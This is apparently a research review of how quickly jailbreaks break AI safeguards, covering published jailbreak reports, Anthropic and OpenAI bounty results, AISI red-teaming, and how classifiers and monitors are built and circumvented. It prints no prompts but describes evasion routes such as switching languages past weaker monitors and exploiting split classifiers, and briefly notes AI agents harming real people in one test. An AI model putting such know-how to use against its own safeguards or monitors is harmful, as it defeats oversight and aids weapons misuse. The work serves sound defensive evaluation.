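| Grok 4, 9 July 2025 | 2 days | NeuralTrust | Instructions for an incendiary device, a drug and a toxin, in 30–67% of attempts | The model's training | None known |
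| gpt-oss, August 2025 | Hours | Pliny the Liberator | Instructions for a drug, an incendiary device, a nerve agent and malware | The model's training, the only layer on a downloaded copy | None known; he posted screenshots |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 1 day | NeuralTrust | A Molotov recipe | The model's training; biology safeguards untested | Tenable got a matching result |
| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 1 day | Tenable | A Molotov recipe | The model's training; biology safeguards untested | NeuralTrust got a matching result |
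| GPT-5, 7 August 2025 | 1 day | SPLX | Low scores across 1,000 scenarios, most of them not about weapons | The model's training and, less often, a basic system prompt | None known |
| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | Under 5 minutes of work | AIM Intelligence | A satirical presentation | Unclear | None known |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 30 minutes | AIM Intelligence | Instructions concerning sarin, anthrax and smallpox | The model's training and, if the biological answers were real, classifiers | None known |
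| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, by May 2026 | None, with an old jailbreak | FAR.AI | Harmful help on 98–100% of requests | The model's built-in safeguards | Another researcher broke it with a different jailbreak |
| ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, 2026 versions | Five turns | Cisco | Information about biological weapons | Unclear | None known |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, 2026 | Reported 9 November 2026 | FAR.AI | Harmful help on up to 99.4% of requests | The model's training | None known |

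### One attacker's hours

The times in the table are mostly calendar times. Attackers rarely publish their working hours, but one safety researcher did. In August 2025 the researcher was generating training data for software that watches AI agents for misconduct, and on the afternoon of 9 September wondered whether a prompt from that project would also work as a jailbreak. Getting it to work reliably on one model took two to three hours. After about three days of checking, the researcher had found that it worked on three of four leading models without being adjusted for any of them.

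Those hours exclude the time spent on the original prompt, which was already close to a jailbreak. The researcher also knew these models well, but had not set out to attack anything and learned only afterwards that others had already published every technique the prompt combined. Pliny separately found a similar jailbreak, which worked on GPT-5.2.

That coincidence bears on Anderson's calculation, in which two searchers almost never find the same flaw because there are a million of them. When two people independently find closely related jailbreaks, the weakness is probably easy to find, and a developer's testers would have had a good chance of finding it too.

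The researcher began reporting the jailbreak to developers in September 2025 and later ran a refined version against 23 models from seven companies. The test used 179 requests about weapons and cyberattacks and counted only replies that an automated judge gave the highest score. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from early 2025, answered all 179 requests, while three newer Anthropic models, including Opus 4.6, answered none. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 blocked 114 of the requests in its ordinary mode and all 179 when it reasoned at length before replying. In its ordinary mode, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 26 of the 29 requests about cyberattacks.

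In September 2025, a few hours of work produced a jailbreak that worked on most of the leading models, but it failed against several of their successors. Some developers may have blocked this particular jailbreak after the researcher reported it, and the researcher did not adapt the prompt to the models that resisted. An attacker with a few more hours might have done better. The zero result for Opus 4.6 therefore doesn't refute the report from AIM Intelligence, which used a different attack.

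Another safety researcher has guessed that jailbreaking basically any model takes about ten hours of effort. That would be a small delay in a biological weapons project, which would take months. The estimate is informal, but it is close to the five to seven hours that Davies gives for his team's attacks on the best-defended subjects.

### Weighing the claims

Companies and hobbyists have little reason to write about models they tried and failed to break, so the share of attempts that succeed is unknown for almost every model in the table. It could be very low even for a model that somebody broke on the first day. FAR.AI is unusual in also publishing results for models on which it found no universal jailbreak.

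Commercial interest affects how companies present their results. Jordà ends by recommending the kind of gateway that NeuralTrust sells, Tenable promotes its monitoring product, and SPLX promotes its guardrails. This is a good reason to distrust the general statistics that come with the transcripts, but not to reject the transcripts themselves, which OpenAI did not dispute. For example, Pignati states twice that 73% of AI deployments have an exploitable weakness, but credits the figure once to NeuralTrust's own data and once to a survey by the research firm Gartner.

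The word "jailbreak" also covers very different results. Most claims from 2025 concern one or a few forbidden answers and do not demonstrate a universal jailbreak. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, has released the first version of a shared framework for grading the severity of jailbreaks, according to Kumari in *Explained*. The framework covers cybersecurity safeguards, so it would not apply to a jailbreak that produces a Molotov cocktail recipe.

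Despite these weaknesses, the reports support the fairly firm conclusion that attackers have often needed no more than a day or two after release to get past refusal training and obtain a single forbidden answer on a subject without extra safeguards. GPT-5 is the best-supported case, and Pliny's record suggests that it was typical of OpenAI's models in 2024 and 2025. Attackers could work this quickly largely because they reused techniques from earlier models, and on DeepSeek-V4-Pro an existing technique worked without changes.

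There is much less public evidence about how quickly outsiders get past classifiers that cover the most dangerous subjects. Only the AIM Intelligence and Cisco claims in the table clearly concern those subjects on models with such classifiers, and neither has independent confirmation.

All these times are also upper limits on how long the first successful attack took. When Tenable announces a success after 24 hours, somebody else may have succeeded after one hour and told nobody. A month without an announcement is likewise weak evidence that nobody has broken the model, since a person who wanted its answers for a crime would have no reason to announce a success.

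## Prize contests and bug bounties

The organiser of a prize contest sets the target and defines success before anyone starts, and can count the people who fail as well as those who succeed. Outside reports on released models rarely offer any of this. The best-documented contests are Anthropic's, which tested successive versions of its Constitutional Classifiers safeguard.

### How Constitutional Classifiers work

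The "constitution" is a plain-language list of the kinds of content the classifiers should allow or block. Anthropic's example is that recipes for mustard are acceptable but recipes for mustard gas are not. A language model uses the list to write many example requests and replies, which are then translated and reworded, or recast in the style of known jailbreaks.

Anthropic trains an input classifier and an output classifier on the results. The output classifier scores the reply as the model writes it and can cut it off partway. To cover a new subject, the company edits the list and generates new examples, without waiting for real attacks to learn from.

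### The prototype bounty

Anthropic received about 800 applications for its first contest on these classifiers and invited 405 people. The invitees tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000 per report. A language model graded each answer against a checklist of key details. An answer passed if it scored at least half of what a model without safeguards would score.

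Over two months, 183 people took an active part, which meant sending at least 15 requests and triggering the classifiers at least three times. Anthropic says they spent more than 3,000 hours in total, which is the low end of its estimate. The mean estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic based the estimate on when people sent requests, adjusted to fit the hours that 69 of them reported, so it is too high if they exaggerated.

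Participants submitted 113 reports. Nine passed on more than six of the ten questions, but none passed on all ten. When Anthropic required as much detail as an unguarded model would give, no report passed on more than five questions, and the best participant's reports combined passed on six. The company paid $95,000, nearly all of it for partial successes.

The finding of "no universal jailbreak" therefore depends on requiring answers to all ten questions. If a simple majority had been enough, at least nine reports would have counted. Anthropic has a good reason for not counting them, because many high-scoring answers had little practical use. Participants had reworded the questions until they were nearly harmless, or had drawn out very long answers that happened to include items on the checklist. But this also makes the 3,000 hours less impressive, because participants spent some of that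 time gaming the checklist instead of trying to beat the classifiers.

One report seemed to pass on all ten questions. Anthropic traced it to a software error that let through up to 128 tokens, or roughly a hundred words, after the output classifier had flagged a reply. The company excluded the report because the classifiers had worked, although that distinction would not have mattered to a real attacker.

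Anthropic also reran a random tenth of the contest's prompts with different safeguards switched on. A model with no safeguards gave a passing answer to about 16% of them, probably a low figure because participants had changed the questions so much. Training the model to refuse reduced this only to 14%, while adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%. The small effect of refusal training fits the outside reports, in which attackers got past it quickly.

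The prototype achieved this, but it would have refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public website, which is too much for any commercial product.

Anthropic argues that partial success is of little use to someone with a long project. In its example, an attacker with a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step has about a 0.6% chance of getting detailed answers to ten steps in a row. The calculation assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, but the contest's questions varied in difficulty, with more than 30 reports passing on the easiest and only four on the hardest. An attacker could also look up a missing step elsewhere.

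### The public demonstration

For a week in February 2025, Anthropic invited anyone to attack a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet guarded by classifiers. These appear to have been the same as, or close to, an updated set that refused far fewer harmless requests than the original one. Anthropic had already tested the updated set on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts, where it cut the success rate from 86% to 4.4%.

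| | Prototype bounty | Public demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Two months | One week, 3–10 February 2025 |
| Entry | By invitation | Open to anyone |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Refusals of ordinary traffic | About 44% | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers, if this was the updated version |
| Feedback | One resubmission per report, after learning which answers had passed | An automated grader, available throughout |
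| Reports or people passing every question | None | Four, one of them with a universal jailbreak |

Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four entrants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged that only one of them, a team of two, had a universal jailbreak. A second had a borderline case, which had to be changed for some questions and needed parts of the answer in the prompt for the last one. The other two got detailed answers to every question but had no single method that met the contest's criteria. Anthropic had promised prizes of $10,000 and $20,000, and it added awards for the remaining two winners, bringing the total to $55,000.

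The company counts 339 participants and about 3,700 hours, or about 11 hours each. Of these participants, 1.2% passed every question and 0.3% found a universal jailbreak. These figures cover only the people who passed at least one question. In all, 13,960 people tried the demonstration and spent more than 10,000 hours on it, or about 43 minutes each. About one in 3,500 of them passed every question.

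Some participants may also have worked much longer than others. The average would be about 11 hours if 300 people tried for two hours each and 39 spent 80 hours each. Anthropic doesn't report how long the winners took, so its figures don't show whether a typical participant would have succeeded with more time.

Even the total effort is a little uncertain. The Decoder (2025) quotes a post by Jan Leike of Anthropic announcing the first full pass on 9 February "after ~300,000 messages and an estimated ~3,700 collective hours". Anthropic later gave the same two totals for the whole week. Either one of the counts is imprecise or they cover different groups of people.

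The timing of the successes is more informative than the averages. All four winners finished in the last two days, so if the demonstration had closed after five days, Anthropic could have reported that nobody had beaten it. In Anderson's model, an attacker is as likely to succeed in the first hour as in any later one. But if each winner had been equally likely to finish on any of the seven days, the chance of all four finishing in the last two would have been less than 1%. Counting only from the third day, when Anthropic announced the prizes, the chance is about 3%. The winners may have shared ideas or worked harder towards the end. They probably also needed several days to learn how the classifiers behaved and to work through eight questions.

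Participants had an easier task than a real attacker in two ways. The automated grader told them whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas someone trying to make a weapon could find out only by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, although on a live product it could have investigated users who repeatedly triggered them and fixed the weaknesses those users found.

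The demonstration produced one universal jailbreak and the prototype's bounty produced none, but this is weak evidence that the prototype was harder to break. If finding a universal jailbreak takes 3,700 hours on average, a bounty of 3,000 hours would end without one 44% of the time, and a bounty of 4,720 hours would do so 28% of the time. The prototype may well still have been stronger, given how much it refused.

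### Later rounds and the January 2026 system

In May 2025, Anthropic opened another bounty, by invitation, offering up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak of unreleased classifiers guarding Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic, 2025). The announcement gives no results, but a January 2026 Anthropic paper reports on a bounty for the same model and the same kind of classifiers, so the paper's figures probably include this round.

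This time people found universal jailbreaks. They sent 695,000 requests and found 13 "high-risk vulnerabilities", which Anthropic defines as attacks that get the model to answer at least six of eight questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Four of the 13 met that standard on all eight questions. The finders estimated that those four took an average of 27 hours each.

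The successful attacks exploited the fact that one classifier checked only the request and the other only the reply. Some replies look harmless unless read alongside the request. Anthropic therefore built an "exchange classifier", which evaluates the reply in the context of the whole conversation. It was harder to beat but cost 50% more to run.

To reduce the computing required, the company arranged its classifiers in two stages. A lightweight first stage screens everything and passes anything suspicious to a more accurate second stage, which decides whether to block it. A false alarm in the first stage therefore only adds some computing. In the final version, the first stage is a probe, a very simple classifier that uses the guarded model's own internal activity. The model already does most of the necessary computing when it writes a reply, so the probe adds almost none. The probe sent about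 5.5% of traffic to the second stage, which combined the probe's score with a separate classifier's to produce the final score.

| System | Requests from testers | High-risk jailbreaks | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions | Computing cost | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and reply classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 at half detail | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 at half detail, after 100 hours | 150 | 0.038% |
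| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | None at close to full detail | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages with a probe | 198,000 | 1 | None at half detail | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, which guarded Claude Sonnet 4.5. They found one high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours. Anthropic concludes that this is its most robust system so far because testers found fewer high-risk jailbreaks per thousand requests than on any earlier one.

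That ranking is based on very few high-risk jailbreaks. If the final system were as weak as the two-stage system before it, 198,000 requests would still produce at most one high-risk jailbreak about 48% of the time. If it were as weak as the original pair of classifiers, the chance would be about 12%. Between rounds, Anthropic also changed which models it guarded, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave later testers the old questions and checklists to practise on.

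The threshold matters here too. Six questions out of eight is 75%, the share that Timm and colleagues require for a universal jailbreak, although they use many more requests. It also meets the definition in a footnote to Anthropic's paper, which requires only a majority of the target questions. By either standard, the reported result would change from no universal jailbreak in 1,736 hours to one found in 30 hours.

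The saving in computing is much better established than the gain in strength. The final system needs 3.5% of the extra computing that the original pair needed. Whether it refuses less depends on which earlier system it is compared with. It flagged 0.05% of requests in a trial on live traffic in December 2025. Anthropic contrasts this with the 0.38% it reported for the classifiers of early 2025, but it had already reduced refusals to 0.073% with later classifiers of the same design. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

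Some of these attacks also made the model's answers much worse. Anthropic used two attacks of the kind that had beaten its older classifiers to ask Claude Opus 4 graduate-level science questions. The model's accuracy fell from its normal 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. The difference between the two attacks suggests that attackers could find methods that harm the answers less, as Zhu and colleagues later found for the most advanced jailbreaks.

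### OpenAI's bounties and other private programmes

OpenAI began its biology bounties in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 to the first person who could get answers to ten biology and chemistry questions with a single prompt in a new conversation. A team that needed several prompts could win $10,000. *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) made the same offer but required that the prompt not trigger moderation. Testing began on 16 September, 40 days after GPT-5's release and therefore too late to inform the decision to release it.

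The next published terms, in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), narrowed the task to five biology questions and covered the model only in the company's desktop coding application. In July 2026, OpenAI (2026) turned the contest into a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, for both GPT-5.5 and the newer GPT-5.6.

These announcements give the terms but not how many people entered, how many succeeded or what OpenAI paid. Entrants sign non-disclosure agreements, so they can't supply the missing results. OpenAI raised the reward for GPT-5.5 only 18 days before testing on that model was due to end, which might mean that nobody had won, or equally that the company wanted more applicants for the permanent programme.

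Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) is now permanent as well. It offers up to $35,000 for each new universal jailbreak on biological questions. Accepted researchers get free access to a copy of the latest model with its live classifiers, but they may not disclose any jailbreak without permission, even after Anthropic has fixed it. After releasing Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also opened a programme for reports of cybersecurity jailbreaks in that model.

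These private programmes may be very useful to the developers, who learn of weaknesses and can repair them, but they add almost nothing to public knowledge of how long it takes to break a model. Outsiders can see that a reward exists, but not how many people, if any, have won it.

### Who enters, and what they keep back

The average return is small, even though the prizes sound large. The prototype bounty paid about $20 per estimated hour of work, and the public demonstration paid about $15 per hour spent by its 339 counted participants. A professional who can charge more than that would need some other reason to enter. Still, most participants in the prototype bounty had jailbreaking experience, and some hunted bugs full time.

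Organisers also choose their entrants. Anthropic had an earlier Claude model score applications for effort, skill and ethics, then invited the highest scorers. Such screening is sensible when the task is to extract information about weapons, but it excludes the people the safeguards are meant to stop. Non-disclosure agreements probably deter others. Pliny the Liberator, who publishes many of his prompts, would have to give up the publicity to take part.

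An entrant may hold back a very good method. Anthropic's terms let the company use everything researchers submit for safety research and model development, so a submitted jailbreak may soon stop working. Someone who knows two methods could reasonably submit the weaker one and keep the stronger for a later contest with a bigger prize. There is no way to measure how often this happens.

Payment rules affect how hard participants try. In the prototype bounty, an answer earned its full reward if it had half the detail of an unguarded model's answer, so participants had little reason to improve it further. Anthropic later raised the top reward, paid less for attacks that worked on only a few questions, and added 5% for each answer that reached three-quarters of the full detail. OpenAI's single-prompt requirement has a different drawback, since a real attacker can use a new prompt for every question.

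An hour in these totals can represent much more or much less than an hour of human thought. For its final system, Anthropic divided the logs into five-minute blocks and counted each block in which a tester sent a request. Someone who thought for an hour and then sent one prompt would add only five minutes to the total. But testers sent about 114 requests per counted hour, or nearly two a minute, which suggests that some used scripts.

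A contest without a winner can still give a rough minimum for how long a system takes to break. If universal jailbreaks took an average of 1,000 hours to find, there would be only a 5% chance of finding none in 3,000 hours. The prototype bounty is therefore good evidence that people like its participants would need more than 1,000 hours on average, but it doesn't set a minimum for people with better skills or tools.

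Bounty participants sent Anthropic's two-stage system 569,000 requests without finding a jailbreak that got the system to answer all eight questions in close to full detail. But Anthropic adds in a footnote that expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the same system, with substantial effort and automated tools.

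## Expert testing before release

Unlike bounty hunters, whose job ends with a successful report, the experts a developer brings in before a release keep working after they report each jailbreak. They wait for the developer to repair the system and then attack the repaired version.

### A round of testing

The developer gives the testers a version of the system, a list of forbidden requests and a marking scheme. For GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July 2026, outside testers used a special API that behaved like the finished product, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). They looked for universal jailbreaks, and an attack passed the initial check if it drew forbidden answers to several sample requests. OpenAI then tried the promising attacks on longer tests, since an attack that works for one reply may fail halfway through a long task. One of these tests was CyberGym, a collection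 of cybersecurity tasks that can take the model hundreds of steps.

Testers give the developer's engineers the full record of each attack so that they can repeat it. The engineers change the system, for instance by tightening a policy or improving a classifier, and run the same attack again. Once the attack fails, the testers get the new version and look for another that works. Davies described this cycle as his team's daily work at AISI. AISI had gone through it with OpenAI on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, and with Anthropic on Constitutional Classifiers.

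After a repair, the engineers can check whether the reported attack still works. They know exactly what to block, so this check is much easier to pass than one in which the testers look for another attack. The testers' check is a better guide to what will happen after release, but developers publish far less about it.

### The AI Security Institute's results

The AI Security Institute (AISI) began testing leading models in November 2023 and had studied more than 30 by the time it published its first overview. By 18 December 2025, the date of the government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet*, AISI had found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it had tested. AISI adds that the jailbroken systems gave forbidden information almost as accurately as a similarly capable model without safeguards would.

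Its best-known result is a 40-fold difference in the time needed to break two models released six months apart. The earlier model took ten minutes and the later one more than seven hours. Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the most heavily defended subjects. A publicly available attack broke the earlier model, but the expert had to develop a new one for the later model.

The government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, presents this as a 40-fold improvement "between model generations". That claim is too strong, because AISI doesn't name the models or their developers, and they may come from different companies. Davies said that among the latest models from different companies, some took his team about 30 minutes and others about five hours. If companies can differ tenfold at the same time, much of the 40-fold gap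 could come from a difference between two companies rather than six months of progress.

The two models may have been about equally hard to break from scratch, if inventing the public attack also took about seven hours. But the earlier model's developer had not blocked that attack, and testing before release should catch this kind of weakness.

The ratio may also understate the progress. Davies said that his team comes up with more sophisticated attacks every time developers improve their defences, so the people who needed seven hours were probably better attackers than they had been six months earlier.

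The measure is a little crude. An attack counts as a success if the model complies at a high rate with requests it should refuse. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* cautions that compliance doesn't show whether the information is accurate or whether a novice could use it.

### Capability and investment

AISI found only a weak relationship between a model's resistance to jailbreaks and its score on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions. The resistance data came from a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan AI, in which people attacked a range of models. The R² was 0.097, so differences in science scores accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in resistance. When Davies started this work, some people expected smarter models to resist jailbreaks by themselves, because they would understand what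 an attacker was trying to do.

A more capable model can be easier to attack. If it understands a language that a weaker monitoring system can't read, an attacker can hold the conversation in that language.

AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort and money a developer puts into them. The competition can't show this, because AISI compared resistance only with capability. Better evidence comes from the model that Davies's team found much harder to break on biology than on other subjects, because the developer's effort varied by subject while the model's capability stayed the same.

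Even there, effort may not be the whole explanation. AISI points out that subjects with few harmless uses may be easier to defend, because a developer can block them broadly without annoying many customers. It also found gaps in well-defended subjects, where a model sometimes answered a malicious request without any jailbreak.

### GPT-5.5

AISI's results for two later models appear in OpenAI's safety reports. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (April 2026) reports that AISI found a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards after six hours of expert work. The jailbreak got the model to produce forbidden content for every malicious request OpenAI had supplied, including in long sessions where the model used tools. OpenAI doesn't give the number of requests, but a 100% success rate would meet FAR.AI's 75% threshold.

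OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times. AISI received a new version to test, but a configuration problem kept it from verifying whether the final safeguards worked before OpenAI released the model.

OpenAI reports that the safeguards on the version it launched blocked every serious cybersecurity jailbreak that its other outside testers had found and OpenAI had verified. It reports similar results in biology, where experts who kept trying could get past the model's training, but a classifier caught the important attacks. These results show that the repairs worked against attacks the engineers already knew about. They don't appear to cover AISI's jailbreak, and they don't show how long the same testers would have needed to find a new one.

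Anderson's arithmetic shows how little one repair may help. If a model has 50 separate weaknesses, and each would take an expert 300 hours on average to find, the expert would find the first one after about six hours, as AISI did. Repairing it would raise the average wait for the next one to only 6.1 hours. To double the wait to 12 hours, the developer would have to repair 25 weaknesses, and finding those would take about 205 hours of expert work. A single repair that closed ten related weaknesses would help more, raising the wait to 7.5 hours.

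### GPT-5.6

OpenAI says it tested GPT-5.6's safeguards more intensively than those of any earlier release, and it describes the work in more detail than it did for GPT-5.5. It spent over 700,000 hours of computing time, measured on Nvidia A100 processors, on automated searches for universal jailbreaks. At an assumed $2 an hour, the searches would have cost over $1.4 million before salaries.

OpenAI scored the best attack from this search by counting how many CyberGym tasks the family's flagship model, GPT-5.6 Sol, completed under the attack. With the blocking switched off, the model completed 83.0% of the tasks, versus 83.6% without the jailbreak, so the attack barely affected its abilities. With the safeguards on, the attack succeeded on 10.0% of tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, the same attack succeeded on 0%.

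FAR.AI and Anthropic would not call a jailbreak with a 10% success rate universal, but it could still be dangerous, because a criminal who tries to break into ten companies may be satisfied with one. The 0% applies to a single attack that the engineers had studied closely. OpenAI expects that some universal jailbreaks will exist for any model, and says it aims to make attackers spend considerable time and effort finding them.

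Human testers at four private red-teaming firms also had access to the system from 3 June, 36 days before OpenAI published the system card. Many had worked on earlier launches, so they already knew OpenAI's policies and had old attacks to build on. OpenAI fixed problems as the testers reported them, and it says it had dealt with all their findings before launch.

AISI found universal jailbreaks for cybersecurity in each of several rounds of testing with OpenAI, often within hours. Some let the model carry out long tasks, such as finding software flaws and developing ways to exploit them, and seemed to leave its abilities intact. OpenAI writes that it has "worked to reproduce and mitigate" these jailbreaks, which is a weaker claim than the one it makes about the private firms' findings. AISI expects further testing to turn up similar jailbreaks.

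| Model | Subject | Expert time to a universal jailbreak | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unnamed model, 2024–2025 | Biological misuse | 10 minutes, with a public attack | Not published |
| Unnamed model, six months later | Biological misuse | More than 7 hours, with a new attack | Not published |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | Cybersecurity | 6 hours | OpenAI updated the safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version |
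| GPT-5.6, July 2026 | Cybersecurity | Often within hours, in every round | OpenAI worked on the reported jailbreaks, and AISI expects to find more |

The subject of the tests changed from biology to cybersecurity, which is harder to defend because security professionals need to ask many of the same questions as criminals. The results therefore don't show that progress stopped after 2025. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 fit this explanation. On a set of deliberately difficult examples, its monitoring system caught 94.8% of the risky cases in biology but only 80.6% in cybersecurity.

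OpenAI also doesn't say how many rounds there were or how long each one took. If AISI needed two hours in the first round and nine in the last, the repairs helped a good deal, but if it needed about five hours every time, they did very little.

AISI found in hours what an automated search had missed in 80 years of processor time, and timing may explain part of the difference. OpenAI doesn't date AISI's rounds, so AISI may have found some of these jailbreaks before the repairs that followed the automated search. The two searches probably also looked in different places, as new testers do in Brady and colleagues' account of ordinary software.

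### What testers can see

AISI also had grey-box access, as in its earlier work with OpenAI. It could read the monitor's reasoning and the exact policy wording, and see the classifiers' verdicts in real time. The four private firms could also see the reasoning and the verdicts.

A combination lock shows why this saves so much time. Suppose the lock has four dials with ten positions each. A thief who learns only whether the lock has opened may have to try all 10,000 combinations. If each dial clicks at the right position, he can solve one dial at a time and needs at most 40 tries.

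Similarly, AISI's testers could see which part of the system had flagged an attempt and work on that part alone. The real saving is probably much smaller than in the example, since ordinary users also learn something from their failures and the layers of a safeguard don't work independently. Nobody has published a direct comparison in which equally skilled teams attack the same model with and without this information.

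"Within hours" is therefore a poor forecast of how long an outsider would need. But an outsider needs the extra information only to find the jailbreak. Once someone has found it, anyone with an ordinary account could try it unless the developer has blocked it.

Giving testers this much access helps the developer because each hour of expert work yields more discoveries. It also makes a failed search more reassuring. If experts who can read a monitor's reasoning find nothing in a month, the system is probably harder to break than one that withstood a month of attacks from people who couldn't read it.

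### GPT-6 Astra and later models

OpenAI delayed parts of the development and release of its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, for several weeks while it strengthened and tested the safeguards, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). The company had concluded that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes how the company replayed jailbreaks from earlier testing and then tried systematic variations on known attacks. Neither the replayed cybersecurity jailbreaks nor the variations produced a successful exploit on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI also searched for new methods and found more jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and it added protections against them. Four private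 firms also tested Astra, and none found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria.

The firms' result is the best evidence in these reports that a model's safeguards can hold up against outside experts. But a jailbreak counted only if it unlocked behaviour that OpenAI's policies block and preserved the model's ability to do the work, so a narrow jailbreak might have been excluded. OpenAI also doesn't report how long the firms spent testing.

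The firms may also have had less information than GPT-5.6's testers. OpenAI mentions giving the firms feedback on blocking decisions at different stages, but doesn't mention showing them the monitor's reasoning. OpenAI's own staff, who could read Astra's reasoning and the internal policies, did find new jailbreaks.

Such differences in criteria make it hard to compare results across models. OpenAI wrote in September that it was working with other companies on a common rating system for jailbreaks, and the Frontier Model Forum has since released the framework that Kumari describes.

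OpenAI reports 200,000 hours of computing for Astra's automated tests and 700,000 for GPT-5.6's, but the two figures aren't comparable. The Astra figure covers only one part of the search, and it counts the computing used by Astra itself but not by the models that attacked it. OpenAI also says its newer attack tools achieve more with the same amount of computing.

The company also measured how often each model refused a fixed set of jailbreak prompts without help from classifiers. GPT-6 Sol, in the last column, is a cheaper model that OpenAI released later in September.

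| Subject of the jailbreak prompts | GPT-5.6 Sol refused | GPT-6 Astra refused | GPT-6 Sol refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology, high risk | 5.8% | 97.3% | 85.8% |
| Biology, severe | 10.3% | 98.2% | 81.3% |
| Violence, moderate | 21.6% | 94.7% | 89.5% |
| Violence, severe | 48.3% | 98.3% | 90.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 59.0% | 91.5% | 79.8% |

These figures exaggerate the improvement, because OpenAI had attacking models write the prompts specifically to beat its earlier models, and such prompts will usually fail on a new model. OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacking model that it had not used in Astra's training, so Astra's high scores can't come only from practice against the same attacker. Astra also did better than its predecessors against attackers that adjusted their approach over several turns. The claim in OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra is "significantly more robust"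 than GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore probably true, but the table is a poor measure of how much more time an attacker would need.

A test by the research organisation SecureBio suggests a smaller improvement. SecureBio sent the models biological requests with their safeguards on. Astra's system refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still answered about one in six, although SecureBio has noted that such answers vary widely in risk. The stricter safeguards also refused more harmless requests, 4.7% compared with 1%.

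OpenAI's account of the red teaming for Astra includes no jailbreak test by AISI, so the series of tests that includes GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 has no result for this more dangerous model. AISI had paused its highest-risk cybersecurity evaluations after AI agents in one of its own tests took action against real people. It resumed most of its work only around the end of September (AI Security Institute, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026). The pause might explain the gap, but it concerned tests of what AI agents can do and may not have affected jailbreak testing.

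GPT-6 Sol and a smaller model, GPT-6 Luna, came out on 22 September with the same safeguards as their GPT-5.6 counterparts. AISI had found universal jailbreaks for those safeguards in every round of testing. Training has made the new models much better at refusing jailbreak prompts, so old attacks might not work without changes, but anyone who already knows how to get past the surrounding monitors has less left to work out.

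AISI has since tested the abilities of a later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, with its safeguards off. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) reports that the model broke into a simulated company network in just over five hours, without human help. AISI had spent five months designing, building and securing the test. The result doesn't show how long the safeguards would last, but it suggests that a jailbreak of such a model would be much more useful to a criminal than a jailbreak of GPT-5.5.

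### How long developers test

OpenAI spent six months on safety work for GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the company was giving staff and outside testers only days to evaluate new models, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient.

The 36 days that outside firms had with GPT-5.6 fall between these two extremes, but the periods cover different work. The six months for GPT-4 included training the model to behave better, and the 2025 report covered evaluations of many kinds of risk. The firms that tested GPT-5.6 concentrated on jailbreaks. No published data series shows whether developers now spend more or less time on safeguards alone.

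The units used to report testing effort also change from one model to the next. OpenAI reported working hours for GPT-5, the expert hours AISI spent attacking GPT-5.5, and computing time plus a starting date for GPT-5.6. For Astra, it gave a partial count of computing time. An outsider can't add these figures up or tell whether the total effort is growing.

The length of testing would be a weak measure of its quality even if developers reported it consistently. Experienced testers who can see inside the safeguards might well find more in five weeks than newcomers without that access would find in six months. But a short schedule limits the number of rounds. If testers need a week to search and engineers need a week to repair, five weeks allow two full rounds and one last search, with no time to repair what it finds. A tight schedule can also leave repairs unchecked, as happened with GPT-5.5,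 when a single configuration problem prevented AISI from checking the last set.

### What testing achieves

Developers reliably block the attacks that testers find before release. OpenAI reduced the success rate of its best automated attack on GPT-5.6 to 0%, and cybersecurity jailbreaks reported on earlier models produced no exploits when OpenAI tried them on Astra. Each finding can therefore protect later models too, if the developer keeps a record of it and tests for it again.

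The evidence that testing makes new attacks harder to find is weaker but still fairly good. AISI credits the rise from ten minutes to seven hours partly to more effort to find and fix universal jailbreaks. It also credits new layers of defence, such as Anthropic's classifiers, and there is no way to tell how much each contributed. A developer that built the same classifiers but barely tested them might have gained some of the same delay.

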